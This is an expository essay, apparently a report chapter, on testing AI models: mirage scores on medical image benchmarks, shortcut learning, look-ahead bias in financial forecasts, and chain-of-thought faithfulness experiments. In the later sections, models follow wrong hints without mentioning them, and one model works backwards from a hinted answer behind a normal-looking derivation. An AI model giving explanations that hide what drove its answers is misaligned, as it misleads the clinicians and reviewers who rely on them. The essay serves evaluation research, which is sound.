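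Many of the answers that models gave without images were nevertheless correct. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. Without them, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy, and the medical benchmarks were among the easiest to answer blind. The researchers call this ratio the mirage score:

mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%

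For example, the MicroVQA benchmark has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 456 of them (43.8%) correctly without the images and 61.5% correctly with them. Its mirage score is 43.8 ÷ 61.5, or about 71%.

The mirage score somewhat understates how much models depend on the images, because some guesses are correct. If every question has five options, a model that depended entirely on the images would still get about 20% right without them, for a mirage score of about 33%. Subtracting those 20 points from the accuracies with and without images lowers GPT-5.1's score from 71% to 57%. The correction matters even more for VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark of yes-or-no questions, because random guesses would be right half the time.

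The researchers also took a small text-only language model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On test questions it had not seen, it beat every leading model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, which guessing can't explain. It also wrote explanations of the X-rays, some of them indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

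So a high score on such a benchmark is poor evidence that a model can read X-rays. The wording of the questions and answers evidently contains many clues to which answer is correct, and the small model had 100,000 examples to learn them from. The radiologists presumably had no such practice, so their lower score doesn't mean they are worse at reading X-rays.

It is less clear what models do when they have the image. Asadi and colleagues removed every MicroVQA question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without images. Only 240 questions remained, and GPT-5.1 got 15.4% of those right with the images. So roughly 600 of its about 640 correct answers were to questions that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without images. GPT-5.1 may still have used the images in those 600 cases, just as a doctor who could guess pneumonia from a patient's cough may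 still look at the X-ray. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

A hospital can learn more about what a model's diagnoses rest on by testing it on the hospital's own recent cases, which are less likely to have been in the training data. It should run the model on each case with the scan, without the scan, and with another patient's scan of the same type. If the diagnosis matches the referral note every time, the model is relying on the note. It may still be useful, but if its explanation cites a shadow on the left lung, that shadow was not the basis for the diagnosis.

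The hospital should remove the scan without telling the model, because a test that announces the missing image can underestimate how well the model does without it. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. They suspect that the model picks up hidden patterns when it behaves as if an image were there, but they did not establish the mechanism.

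The explanations that the model wrote without a scan can also join the planted cases that reviewers check.

With tables of numbers, the equivalent is to scramble an input or strip out its information, as Nagel did with the stock-market predictors.

### Looking for shortcuts

A model's output can depend on its input but rest on the wrong information in it. Hackstadt's *Beyond Explainability* describes a 2021 investigation of a sepsis model from Epic, a US supplier of hospital record systems. The investigation found that the model performed worse than the company claimed and relied on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a diagnostic test. A warning based on such an order is of little use to the doctor who placed it. Withholding the records from the model would not have exposed this problem, because its output did depend on them.

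A faithful explanation might not expose the problem either. Suppose an attribution tool lists "blood culture ordered" as the leading factor. A clinician would probably find this reasonable, since doctors order blood cultures for patients with sepsis. To catch the shortcut, the reviewer has to ask when each input entered the record and whether it would exist if nobody had suspected the disease. She can then remove the inputs that depend on suspicion and measure accuracy only on predictions made before the first of them appeared.

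Treatment can leave similar clues. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays. A model that learned to detect drains would do well on patients who already have a diagnosis but could miss those who still need one.

Some shortcuts are invisible to people. In 2024, a team led by Dartmouth Health, a New Hampshire hospital system, trained models to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that the predictions were surprisingly accurate, although they had no medical basis. The models relied on patterns such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. Presumably, patients at different clinics also had different diets. According to Medical Economics (2024), when the researchers tried to remove these patterns,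 the models learned other hidden ones.

Reviewers can train a similar model on the same images to predict something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as the hospital or the year of the scan. If it succeeds, the images contain traces of that information that the diagnostic model could also use. This doesn't prove that the diagnostic model uses them, but the risk is serious if the disease was more common at some hospitals or in some years.

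Covering parts of an image can show which parts a model depends on, but it can also miss shortcuts. In the experiments described in *Mask of Truth*, this method gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. For glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors look for in photographs of the back of the eye, the accuracy figures showed no sign of a shortcut. Feature attributions did not settle the matter, because a model can rely on the correct region and still use the wrong feature there.

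#### When nobody knows what the shortcut is

All these checks require someone to first suspect a particular influence on the output, such as a test order or a scanner. In *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (2026), Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues at the drug company AstraZeneca propose a method, DECAT, that does not. It applies to models that combine several types of data about the same tumour, such as microscope slides and measurements of gene activity. The idea is that many biological processes leave traces in more than one type of data, and that a prediction based on such a process should remain accurate when the mix of patients changes.

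DECAT works on the internal numbers that a trained model computes for each patient, and asks four things about them:

1. Do the numbers from a patient's slide and gene data agree more closely than those from randomly paired patients?
2. Do they predict the outcome better than they predict shuffled outcomes?
3. Does the predictive part appear in both types of data or only in one?
4. Does the prediction stay stable across groups with different mixes of patients?

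DECAT uses the answers to place the model's signal in one of four classes: shared by both types of data, specific to one, spurious, or absent. It treats instability across groups as a sign of a spurious signal, whatever the other answers are. If the evidence is too weak, it returns "indeterminate".

Steiner and colleagues applied it to data from 8,979 patients with 32 types of cancer. One task was to predict from slides whether a tumour had an above-average number of mutations. When they compared patients only with others who had the same type of cancer, one model's AUROC fell by 0.24, because much of its apparent ability to predict mutations had come from distinguishing types of cancer.

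Suppose, for example, that a dataset has equal numbers of two cancers, A and B, and that 80% of A tumours and 20% of B tumours have many mutations. A model that recognises only the type, and scores every A above every B, has an AUROC of 0.80. Within each type its AUROC is 0.5, because it has learned nothing about mutations. Its explanation might still list cell features that a pathologist can see on the slide, because A tumours do have those features.

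DECAT flagged the problem without being given each patient's cancer type, and it began to do so while the overall AUROC still looked fine. If the reviewer already suspects a factor such as cancer type, it is simpler to calculate the AUROC within each group. DECAT is more useful for factors that nobody recorded.

DECAT is much better at detecting a problem than at ruling one out. Some models do not separate information shared by the slides and the gene data from information found in only one of them. When Steiner and colleagues tested DECAT on two such models, it labelled more than 90% of spurious signals as shared. In simulations, these false labels became more common as the number of patients grew, so a larger study would have made the wrong answer look more certain. DECAT also detects a confounder only if the patient groups differ in a way that involves it. In simulations where they did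 not, it caught only 4% to 5% of the spurious signals.

The researchers acknowledge that even a correct "shared" label does not prove that a prediction rests on biology. If one hospital prepared both the slide and the gene sample, the prediction may rest on traces that its preparation left in both.

### Looking for remembered outcomes

A language model that forecasts the stock market of 2020 was probably trained on text about what happened that year, so its accuracy may come from outcomes in its training data, a problem called look-ahead bias. A reader can't detect this from the explanation, because the model can write the same paragraph about loans and profit margins whether it worked out the answer or recalled it.

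*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) proves that a model's forecasts of events it has already seen can't show how well it would have done without that knowledge. A correct forecast could come from skill or from recall. A wrong one doesn't settle the question either, because the model may have memorized the outcome but not recalled it for this prompt, or it may be imitating someone who doesn't know the outcome. The only way to find out would be to compare the model with a copy trained on the same text, excluding everything written after the date it is forecasting from, and such copies rarely exist.

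Telling the model to forget what happened after a given date does not help. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to forecast whether quarterly growth in US GDP would exceed 2.5%, and told it to ignore everything after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before that date and 98.0% of the time for quarters after it. For quarters after its training cutoff in October 2023, its accuracy was 40%. The 40% figure can be based on only a few quarters, but no economist forecasts growth with 98% accuracy.

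The problem also affects tasks that don't look like forecasts. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of classifying the tone of a 2007 newspaper article about housing. A model that knew only what people knew then might call it optimistic, while one that has read about the 2008 crash might call it negative. They suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would plausibly change if she knew what happened next. If so, the model's answer is suspect.

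#### The look-ahead test

A single forecast cannot show whether the model remembered the outcome, but a large set of forecasts may contain signs that it did. In *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) start from the idea that a model is more likely to remember the outcome if it has seen the news before.

Their example is a headline from 28 July 2020, "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients". They ask the model whether this is good or bad for the share price in the short term. The model could reason about what a government loan is worth to a struggling camera company. It could also answer without reasoning if its training data included a news article from the next day, which reported that the shares had risen so fast that they set off 20 automatic trading halts, and had ended 318% higher.

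The test has five steps.

1. **Measure how familiar the headline is.** A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. Words like "to" are predictable in any text, but a rare word is much easier to predict if the model has seen the headline before. Gao and colleagues therefore take the least likely 20% of the tokens and calculate the geometric mean of their probabilities, which they call the lookahead propensity, or LAP. If a headline had ten tokens, and the two least likely had probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04, its LAP would be √(0.01 × 0.04) = 0.02.
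2. **Record the forecast.** "Good" counts as +1, "neutral" as 0 and "bad" as −1.
3. **Look up the share's return on the next day.**
4. **Repeat this for many headlines and fit a regression:**

   return = β₁ × forecast + β₂ × LAP + β₃ × (forecast × LAP) + error

If β₃ is positive, the forecasts predict returns better when the headline is more familiar to the model, which Gao and colleagues take as evidence of look-ahead bias. The next step is to repeat the test on headlines published after the model's release. These outcomes can't have been in the model's training data, so β₃ should no longer be positive.

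Gao and colleagues ran the test with Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, on 91,361 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023. Without LAP in the regression, a rise of one standard deviation in the forecast was associated with a next-day return 0.197 percentage points higher. Raising LAP by one standard deviation increased that effect by 0.077 points, or more than a third. The forecasts seemed to work especially well for small companies. Earlier researchers had attributed this to slower trading in those companies' shares, but the advantage also grew with LAP.

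The final step used the older Llama 2, because its release in 2023 left more time for new headlines to appear. β₃ was positive for headlines from before the release, but slightly negative and not statistically significant for those from September 2023 to December 2024.

This last step is essential because a positive β₃ could also mean that familiar headlines are clearer. Companies announce good results in much the same words every quarter, so such a headline might be easy for a model to predict and interpret even if its training data didn't include the outcome. If that were the explanation, familiarity should have continued to help after the model's release, but it didn't.

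More seriously, scores like LAP may not measure memory at all. In *MemGuard-Alpha*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested five scores designed to detect training text on seven small language models. At first, the scores seemed very good at identifying which models had a given date in their training data. After the researchers corrected for some models producing higher scores than others on everything, the AUROC fell to between 0.487 and 0.537, close to guessing. The paper's first version had reported that filtering out "remembered" signals improved trading results by 49%. The researchers withdrew that claim after an audit found, among other errors, that they had charged trading costs to the competing strategies but not to their own.

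These models were much smaller than Llama 3.3 and may have memorized less, so the result does not refute Gao and colleagues. Roy and colleagues also report that LAP now prompts the model to recall an answer from the date alone. This seems better because it tests more directly whether the model has memorized what happened.

Look-ahead bias doesn't always matter much. Roy and colleagues cite research on language models trained only on text from before each forecast date. Trading on their forecasts earned about as much for the risk taken as trading on those of a much larger conventional model, so look-ahead bias must have been modest in that case. It may be larger in the forecasts a reviewer is checking, but she shouldn't assume that every good backtest merely reflects what the model memorized.

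#### Why masking names and dates fails

A popular remedy is to hide names and dates so that the model can't tell which event it is forecasting. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tried this on an earnings call from Ethan Allen, an American furniture company, masking the company, people, places, dates and numbers. The remaining text was mostly generic talk about backlogs and advertising, with a few details such as design centres and a change in tax law. GPT-4o still identified the company, the quarter and the year.

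GPT-4o identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft from all of their masked calls. For Apple, it also gave the right quarter and year 93.2% of the time. These are some of the most written-about companies in the world, so the rates for obscure firms are probably lower.

Masking has failed if the model can name the company, but it may also have failed if the model can't. The model may still recognise the general situation, such as a year in which shipping delays hit every manufacturer, and recall how that year ended. Removing more details can make recognition harder, but it also removes information needed to make a forecast without recalling the outcome. If accuracy then drops, nobody can tell whether the model can no longer recall the outcome or no longer has enough evidence to predict it.

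This weakens one of the best-known claims in the field. In *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024) gave GPT-4 companies' accounts without names or dates and asked whether earnings would rise or fall. According to CXO Advisory's *AIs for Financial Statement Analysis?*, GPT-4 was right 60% of the time, against 53% for human analysts. Kim and colleagues wrote that GPT-4's forecasts did not come from memory of its training data, and that it produced useful narrative insights about a company's future.

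On 20 February 2025, Nikolaev withdrew the paper from the preprint server. A policy brief on the same work, *Large language models and the future of financial analysis*, has also been withdrawn "temporarily" for revision, at the author's request. Neither notice gives a reason, so the withdrawals do not show that the result was wrong. People still cite it as established, but they should not.

However, *Caution Ahead* (2025) reports that language models are extremely poor at numerical reasoning, and argues that look-ahead bias may explain much of their apparent skill in accounting and finance. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the figures in financial statements reduced models' accuracy to chance. If GPT-4 could not do the arithmetic, its forecasts probably did not come from its insights about profit margins.

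### Testing on new sites and dates

Testing a model on events that happened after its training ended prevents it from relying on remembered outcomes. Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, did this with trading agents built on five recent language models. The agents decided whether to bet on a company's shares just before it announced its earnings. The test covered 598 announcements by large US companies in 2020, 2022 and 2026, and each agent decided twice for each announcement, once with the company's name and once without it.

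Some of the agents reasoned in stages, as an analyst might, about what the market expected and how similar companies had fared. A simple statistical model given the same numbers did better, and none of the agents reliably beat a rule of buying before every announcement. An agent based on Google's Gemini made the largest gain, earning 0.33% per announcement before its training cutoff when it knew the company's name, but it lost 0.26% per announcement after the cutoff.

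Wang also withheld the news and gave a model only the company's stock symbol and the dates. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, gave the correct direction for 59.2% of announcements before its cutoff and 53.3% after it. A reviewer can use this as a quick test for memory, because the model had no news to analyse. However, the gap of about six percentage points could be chance, since its standard error would be about four points even if the 598 announcements were split equally across the cutoff.

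Small samples are the main weakness of testing on new dates. A reviewer needs about 780 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of telling a forecaster who is right 55% of the time from a coin toss. Forecasts for different shares on the same day are not independent, because shares tend to rise and fall together. Roy and colleagues estimated that they would need 862 trading days to detect an effect of the size they observed, but they had 277. A few months of results after the cutoff are therefore weak evidence for or against skill.

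Medical models are usually tested on data from a new hospital, but not every hospital's data makes a good test. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a study from early in the pandemic, examined models trained on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another, and found that they owed most of their performance to shortcuts. The study also warns that testing on outside data may not expose these shortcuts, because the same ones can exist there. If a second dataset also took its infected and uninfected patients from different sources, a model could pass by telling the sources apart.

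The reviewer should choose a site where the suspected shortcut does not predict the disease. If she suspects the scanner, she needs a hospital that uses the same scanner for sick and healthy patients. If she suspects test orders, she needs one that orders the test for everybody on admission. A distant hospital with the same practices as the first will mostly produce the same results.

A test that uses dates after a language model's training cutoff can also become invalid when the model is upgraded. New versions tend to have later cutoffs, so their training data may include the outcomes being tested. A bank that upgrades its model has to start the test again, with forecasts it records before anyone knows the outcome.

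## Testing whether a written explanation reflects how the model reached its answer

If a model's diagnoses hold up at new hospitals and get worse when the scan is missing, the model evidently uses the scan. But its written explanation, such as a paragraph about a shadow on the left lung, may still have little to do with how it reached the diagnosis. To test the explanation, a reviewer changes something, such as a fact in the case or a step in the reasoning, and checks whether the answer changes as the explanation implies it should. Several teams have run such tests on medical exam questions. The written explanations did poorly, although some of the most striking numbers are weaker evidence than they seem.

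### Four conditions for a faithful chain of thought

Barez and colleagues set four conditions. In their example, a model has to find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. It works out that the third side is 13 cm, adds up the sides and answers 30 cm.

- Causal relevance: each step matters to the answer. If someone replaces a step with its opposite and the model still gives the same answer, the step was irrelevant.
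- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the reasoning. Suppose the prompt contains the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model writes the same steps as before but ends with 32 cm. That answer came from the hint.
- Completeness: the reasoning includes every factor that was critical to the answer. In the example with the hint, it leaves one out.
- Soundness: the steps meet the standards of the subject, such as the rules of logic or law.

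Soundness doesn't really belong with the other conditions for faithfulness. An explanation that accurately describes a model's bad reasoning is still faithful, and a reviewer would find it useful. Barez and colleagues seem right to concede, for this reason, that soundness is not a strict requirement, but they then include it among the conditions they consider jointly necessary.

### Removing a cited fact

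The simplest test is to delete a fact that the explanation cites and ask the question again. If the answer changes, the fact probably mattered. If the answer stays the same, the fact wasn't necessary, but the model may still have used it.

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran this test on 150 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a benchmark of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. They used GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, and five open models: GLM-4.7-Flash, MiniMax-M2.5, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and two medical models, MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-8B. Each model answered a question and listed the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts. (The models' scores in the paper's main results average 25%,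 a small discrepancy.)

One of their cases shows how the scoring works. A newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and one large artery leaving her heart instead of the usual two. Her mother took lithium and has a history of alcohol use disorder. Asked which further finding was most likely, GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone, which fits the genetic disorder DiGeorge syndrome, and cited five concepts.

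| Cited concept | Answer after removal | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed jaw and palate | Same | 0 |
| Heart defect | Changed to an X-ray sign of a blocked bowel | 1 |
| Mother's substance use | Same | 0 |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | 1 |
| Low parathyroid hormone | Changed | 1 |

The case therefore scores 3 out of 5, or 0.60. The printed case doesn't mention DiGeorge syndrome, which the model inferred, so it is unclear how the researchers removed it. Low parathyroid hormone appears only as an answer option. Deleting that option would have forced the model to choose another, and if the researchers deleted nothing, the model gave a new answer to an unchanged question. Neither result would show that the concept produced the original answer. Of the other three concepts, which are facts in the case, only one changed the answer when removed.

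Even the result for the heart defect could be chance, because GPT-4o-mini also changed its answer once when Bolla and colleagues reworded this question three times while keeping every clinical detail.

#### Answers that change anyway

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question. Bolla and colleagues do not describe subtracting these changes from their scores. They did measure them in another part of the study, by asking each question ten times. If a model gives its most common answer with probability *p*, the probability that two runs disagree is

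between 1 − p and 1 − p².

OpenBioLLM gave the same answer in 73% of runs on average, so two runs on an unchanged question would disagree 27% to 47% of the time. Its answers changed after 28% of the removals of facts it had cited. If the removal test used the same settings, variation between runs alone could explain its entire score. DeepSeek-R1 was 92% consistent, which implies that two runs would disagree only 8% to 15% of the time. Its answers changed after 33% of the removals, so some of the facts it cited evidently did matter.

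A reviewer should therefore ask both versions of a question many times and compare how often the model gives its original answer. Suppose it does so in 23 of 25 runs with a cited fact included and in 20 of 25 with the fact removed. The difference is 12 percentage points with a standard error of about 10, so it could easily be chance. A drop to 5 of 25 would be clear evidence that the fact affected the answer.

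#### Facts that can replace one another

A more basic problem is that when one finding is removed, the others may still be enough for the diagnosis. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia whenever it sees at least two of four signs: fever, cough, crackling sounds in the lungs and a shadow on the X-ray. If a patient has all four, removing any one leaves three, so the diagnosis doesn't change and the explanation scores zero, even though the model used every sign it cited.

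A low score therefore doesn't prove that the model made up its reasons. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant clues can remain after a removal, but they still call concepts that fail the test "post-hoc rationalisations".

Redundancy may also explain their oddest result, that removing a cited concept changed 39.8% of wrong answers but only 21.2% of right ones. They suspect, perhaps correctly, that models reach many right answers through shortcuts and then justify them with plausible medicine. But the questions that models get right probably include many textbook cases, in which several findings point to the same diagnosis. Models are also probably less certain when they are wrong, so their wrong answers would change more often when they are asked again. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so it doesn't show that an explanation is more suspicious when the answer is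 right.

McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, dealt with one of the problems by asking every version of each question 25 times. They measured how strongly each concept affected the answers, then correlated this with how important the model's explanation made it seem. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. On MedQA, the more accurate models again scored lower:

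| Model | Accuracy | Faithfulness score (90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92% | 0.17 (−0.11 to 0.47) |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 0.22 (−0.07 to 0.51) |
| Llama 3 8B | 44% | 0.29 (−0.01 to 0.59) |

With only 20 questions, the intervals overlap almost completely, so these results can't establish that better models produce less faithful explanations. Repeating the questions doesn't solve the redundancy problem either.

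To deal with redundancy, a reviewer can remove all the cited facts together. If the model still gives the same answer, it did not need those facts. If the answer changes, the result is harder to interpret, because removing most of the facts in a case might change the answer whichever facts they were. The reviewer should therefore restore the cited facts, remove the same number of uncited ones, and see whether this changes the answer less.

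#### Making the model quote its evidence

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. They required every reasoning step to include an exact quotation from the question, so that they would remove only concepts that appeared in it. They then blacked out one quotation at a time. The answer changed after only 10% to 12% of these redactions.

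Redundancy affects this test too. In one case, a baby has repeated infections, pale skin and silver hair. The researchers blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but this removed almost no information because the next sentence still mentioned his several hospital stays for bacterial infections.

The paper also reports that redactions improved the models' answers more often than they harmed them, which would be strong evidence that the cited facts were useless. The rates behind this claim come from groups of very different sizes. ChatGPT-5 originally got 92 questions right and 8 wrong. Redactions spoiled about 5% of the right answers and corrected about 31% of the wrong ones. Per 100 questions, that makes

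92 × 0.05 ≈ 4.6 answers spoiled, and 8 × 0.31 ≈ 2.5 corrected.

On balance, the redactions lowered accuracy by about two points, and accuracy also fell for the other two models. Wrong answers are probably easier to change because the model was unsure of them. Also, 8 questions is a very small sample.

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning, and presents the experiment by Afolabi and colleagues as the closest thing to a solution. It describes the experiment as removing reasoning steps, but Afolabi and colleagues removed facts from the question. It also repeats the claim that removals helped about as often as they harmed. The experiment shows that a single cited fact rarely decides an exam answer, but it does not show whether the models reasoned from the cited facts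 together.

### Altering the question

A reviewer can also change a fact instead of removing it, such as by turning "reports fever" into "does not report fever". An explanation passes if the reasoning reflects the new fact and the answer changes when it should. It clearly fails if the model still describes the old fact, or if the answer changes and nothing in the reasoning explains why.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*. (They are a different team from the dermatology study's.) In one example, they asked Llama-3.1-8B which of four drugs prevents acute mountain sickness, which climbers get when they ascend too fast. It correctly chose acetazolamide. They then changed one word to make the question about chronic mountain sickness, a different condition. The model wrote that mountain sickness is "also known as acute mountain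 sickness", explained how to treat the acute form, and chose acetazolamide again.

Acetazolamide may still be the best of the four options, so keeping the answer isn't necessarily a mistake. But the explanation is about the wrong disease. A reader who knew only that the answer was right and that each sentence was medically reasonable could easily miss this.

Xu and colleagues made 10,615 changes of this type across 11 open models and four medical benchmarks. They swapped patients' ages or sexes, negated symptoms and reversed words for severity.

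| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning registered the change | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not register it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The main finding is that neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change in 72.9% of cases. An automatic rule checked whether the reasoning reflected it, mostly by looking for the new word. The rule would miss a paraphrase, so the researchers also had a language model judge the meaning, which gave a similar figure of 74.3%.

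The 72.9% is still hard to interpret. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and found that the original answer remained defensible in 98.5% of them, so the models were usually right to keep their answers. If a change doesn't affect the answer, a good explanation may have no reason to mention it. Someone explaining which drug prevents mountain sickness doesn't need to say whether the patient is 40 or 75. The figure combines such harmless omissions with cases like the Llama example, where the reasoning contradicts the question.

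In the right-hand column, answers changed in 19.5% of cases, and the reasoning reflected the altered fact in only about 15% of those. This appears to violate completeness, because the reader would not learn that the edit had changed the answer. However, Xu and colleagues also made harmless edits, such as adding an irrelevant sentence. Across all their edits to questions and reasoning, the clinically important ones changed answers at most 8 percentage points more often than the harmless ones. Some of the answers probably changed because the models were sensitive to any change in wording.

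The rate also varied greatly by model. It was 95.9% for BioMistral-7B, which wrote only about 21 words of reasoning, and 50.9% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 trained to reason at length. Meditron-7B had the lowest rate, 25.6%, mainly because its answers changed so often without explanation. All 11 models are small, with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. The audit also included GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, but the 72.9% does not cover them because the researchers had not stored the reasoning those models wrote.

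A hospital repeating this test should choose changes that a clinician agrees ought to alter the diagnosis. If the model then keeps both its answer and its reasoning, it has failed, and nobody has to argue about whether the explanation could reasonably leave out the change.

### Corrupting the reasoning

Another test keeps the question the same but alters the chain of thought. The reviewer cuts the text short, deletes a step or replaces a claim with its opposite, then has the model continue from the altered text. If the answer changes, the model was probably using the text. If it doesn't, the model may have been able to reach the answer without it.

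Barez and colleagues describe a model that explained why the square root of 144 is 12. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12", the model still answered 12. It had probably memorised the answer, so it had more than one route to 12. In other experiments, when researchers blocked one route inside a model, the model used another.

Xu and colleagues corrupted the written reasoning of all 14 of their models in five ways: cutting it in half, deleting a step, changing a number, inserting an irrelevant sentence and swapping two neighbouring steps. For 12 of the models, average accuracy changed by no more than 1.7 percentage points. They also had nine of the open models answer without writing any reasoning first. The median difference in accuracy was 0.4 points in favour of answering directly.

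Together, these two results are better evidence than the 72.9%. They suggest that, on exam questions like these, the small models didn't need the reasoning they wrote. But some of the corruptions were mild. Swapping two steps may leave an argument intact, and an irrelevant sentence should not change a good reasoner's answer. The models could also still see the question and solve it again from the beginning. And accuracy can stay the same while answers change, if as many become right as become wrong. A reviewer should count changed answers and include at least one corruption that reverses the central claim.

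A changed answer isn't conclusive either. Barez and colleagues point out that the damaged text may be unlike anything the model would write, so the answer may change because the text is unusual. A useful comparison is to reword the reasoning without altering its meaning, which should leave the answer unchanged. If the answer does change, the model may be relying on details of the wording that mean nothing to a human reader, and the reviewer can't treat the changes that followed the damaged text as evidence about the argument.

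These results might not apply to harder tasks. A model can recall a textbook diagnosis in one go, but it may need to write down intermediate results to work through a complicated case. Barez and colleagues accept that written reasoning is more likely to contribute to the answer in such cases. They also cite experiments in which models did better when they could write meaningless dots before answering, apparently because this let them do more computation. So even when writing out its reasoning helps a model, the answer may not depend on what the reasoning says.

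### Adding a hint

In a hint test, the researcher adds a suggestion to the question, usually a wrong one, such as "the correct answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint caused the switch. The explanation passes if it mentions the hint and fails if it gives only medical reasons for B. A pass is limited evidence, because a model's explanations may mention an obvious hint but still leave out other influences, such as the patient's age.

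Afolabi and colleagues gave wrong hints to the same three models on the same 100 questions.

| Model | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Mentioned using the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude's greater openness did not make it more accurate. It followed the hint about as often when it mentioned it as when it didn't.

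The zeros are probably a little too low, because the detection program counted only phrases that contained the word "hint", and the models had only two to four sentences for their reasoning. A model could also reasonably treat a line that begins "Hint: the correct answer is" as information from someone who knows the answer. But similar hints are common in hospitals, such as a referral letter that mentions "probable pneumonia".

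The researchers also tried to influence the models more subtly by showing them three example questions whose answer was always B. This had almost no effect, and the models wrongly chose B at most 2% of the time. In an earlier experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, a similar trick cut the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36%. Newer models may no longer have this weakness, or MedQA may be so easy for them that they don't rely on such a clue.

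Training models to reason at length seems to make them acknowledge hints more often, but they still often fail to. In tests on general questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Another team got 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained to reason at length. The two figures for DeepSeek-R1 show how much the result depends on the hint and on who judges whether the model acknowledged it.

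#### The case that hint tests are too harsh

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these tests overstate the problem. They ran a hint test on three small models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, and at least 80% of the explanations failed. They then looked for signs that the failed explanations were still related to the answers.

One check replaced the whole explanation with three dots. If the answer did not depend on the explanation, it would stay the same. In many settings, the answer changed for more than 20% of the failed explanations, and in one for 60%. With two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B, the highest figure was 72%. For some kinds of hint, however, almost none of the answers changed.

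They also had each model answer the same question many times, and counted how often at least one of the explanations mentioned the hint. When the hint was the opinion of a Stanford professor, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 90% with 16 attempts. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many explanations were just incomplete. This is their weakest argument. If a model mentioned the hint in only 13% of its explanations, the chance of at least one mention in 16 independent attempts would be

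1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 89%.

A clinician reads one explanation, and in this example it would leave out the hint 87% of the time.

Their best argument uses causal mediation analysis, a method for separating the different routes by which a cause has its effect. A hint could change the answer directly, or it could change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. To separate the two, they combined the question with and without the hint with the reasoning the model had written with and without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives the hinted answer a probability of

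- 0.10 with no hint and the original reasoning
- 0.35 with the hint and the original reasoning
- 0.40 with no hint and the reasoning it wrote after seeing the hint.

The direct effect is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25, and the effect through the reasoning is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. In the small models, the effect through the reasoning was significant even when the reasoning never mentioned the professor's opinion, so the reasoning did influence the answer.

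(The language model that decided whether an explanation mentioned the hint was unreliable, with a precision of 36%. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the checks on explanations that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.)

This is good evidence that written reasoning can affect the answer, but it shouldn't reassure a reviewer much. Suppose a referral letter leads a model to emphasise a faint shadow, and that emphasis leads it to diagnose pneumonia. If the explanation mentions the shadow but not the letter, it fails the completeness condition, because it omits a factor that changed the answer. Whether we call the explanation unfaithful or incomplete matters less than the risk that the doctor may count the letter and the model as two independent opinions.

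### Looking inside the model

All these tests look only at the model's inputs and outputs, which is why redundant facts cause so much trouble. Researchers with access to a model's internals can sometimes see how it reached its answer.

Barez and colleagues describe a model given a trigonometry problem with an added hint, "the answer is 4". Its written derivation seemed to proceed normally and ended at 4. When researchers traced the computation, they found that the model had instead started from 4 and worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to that answer.

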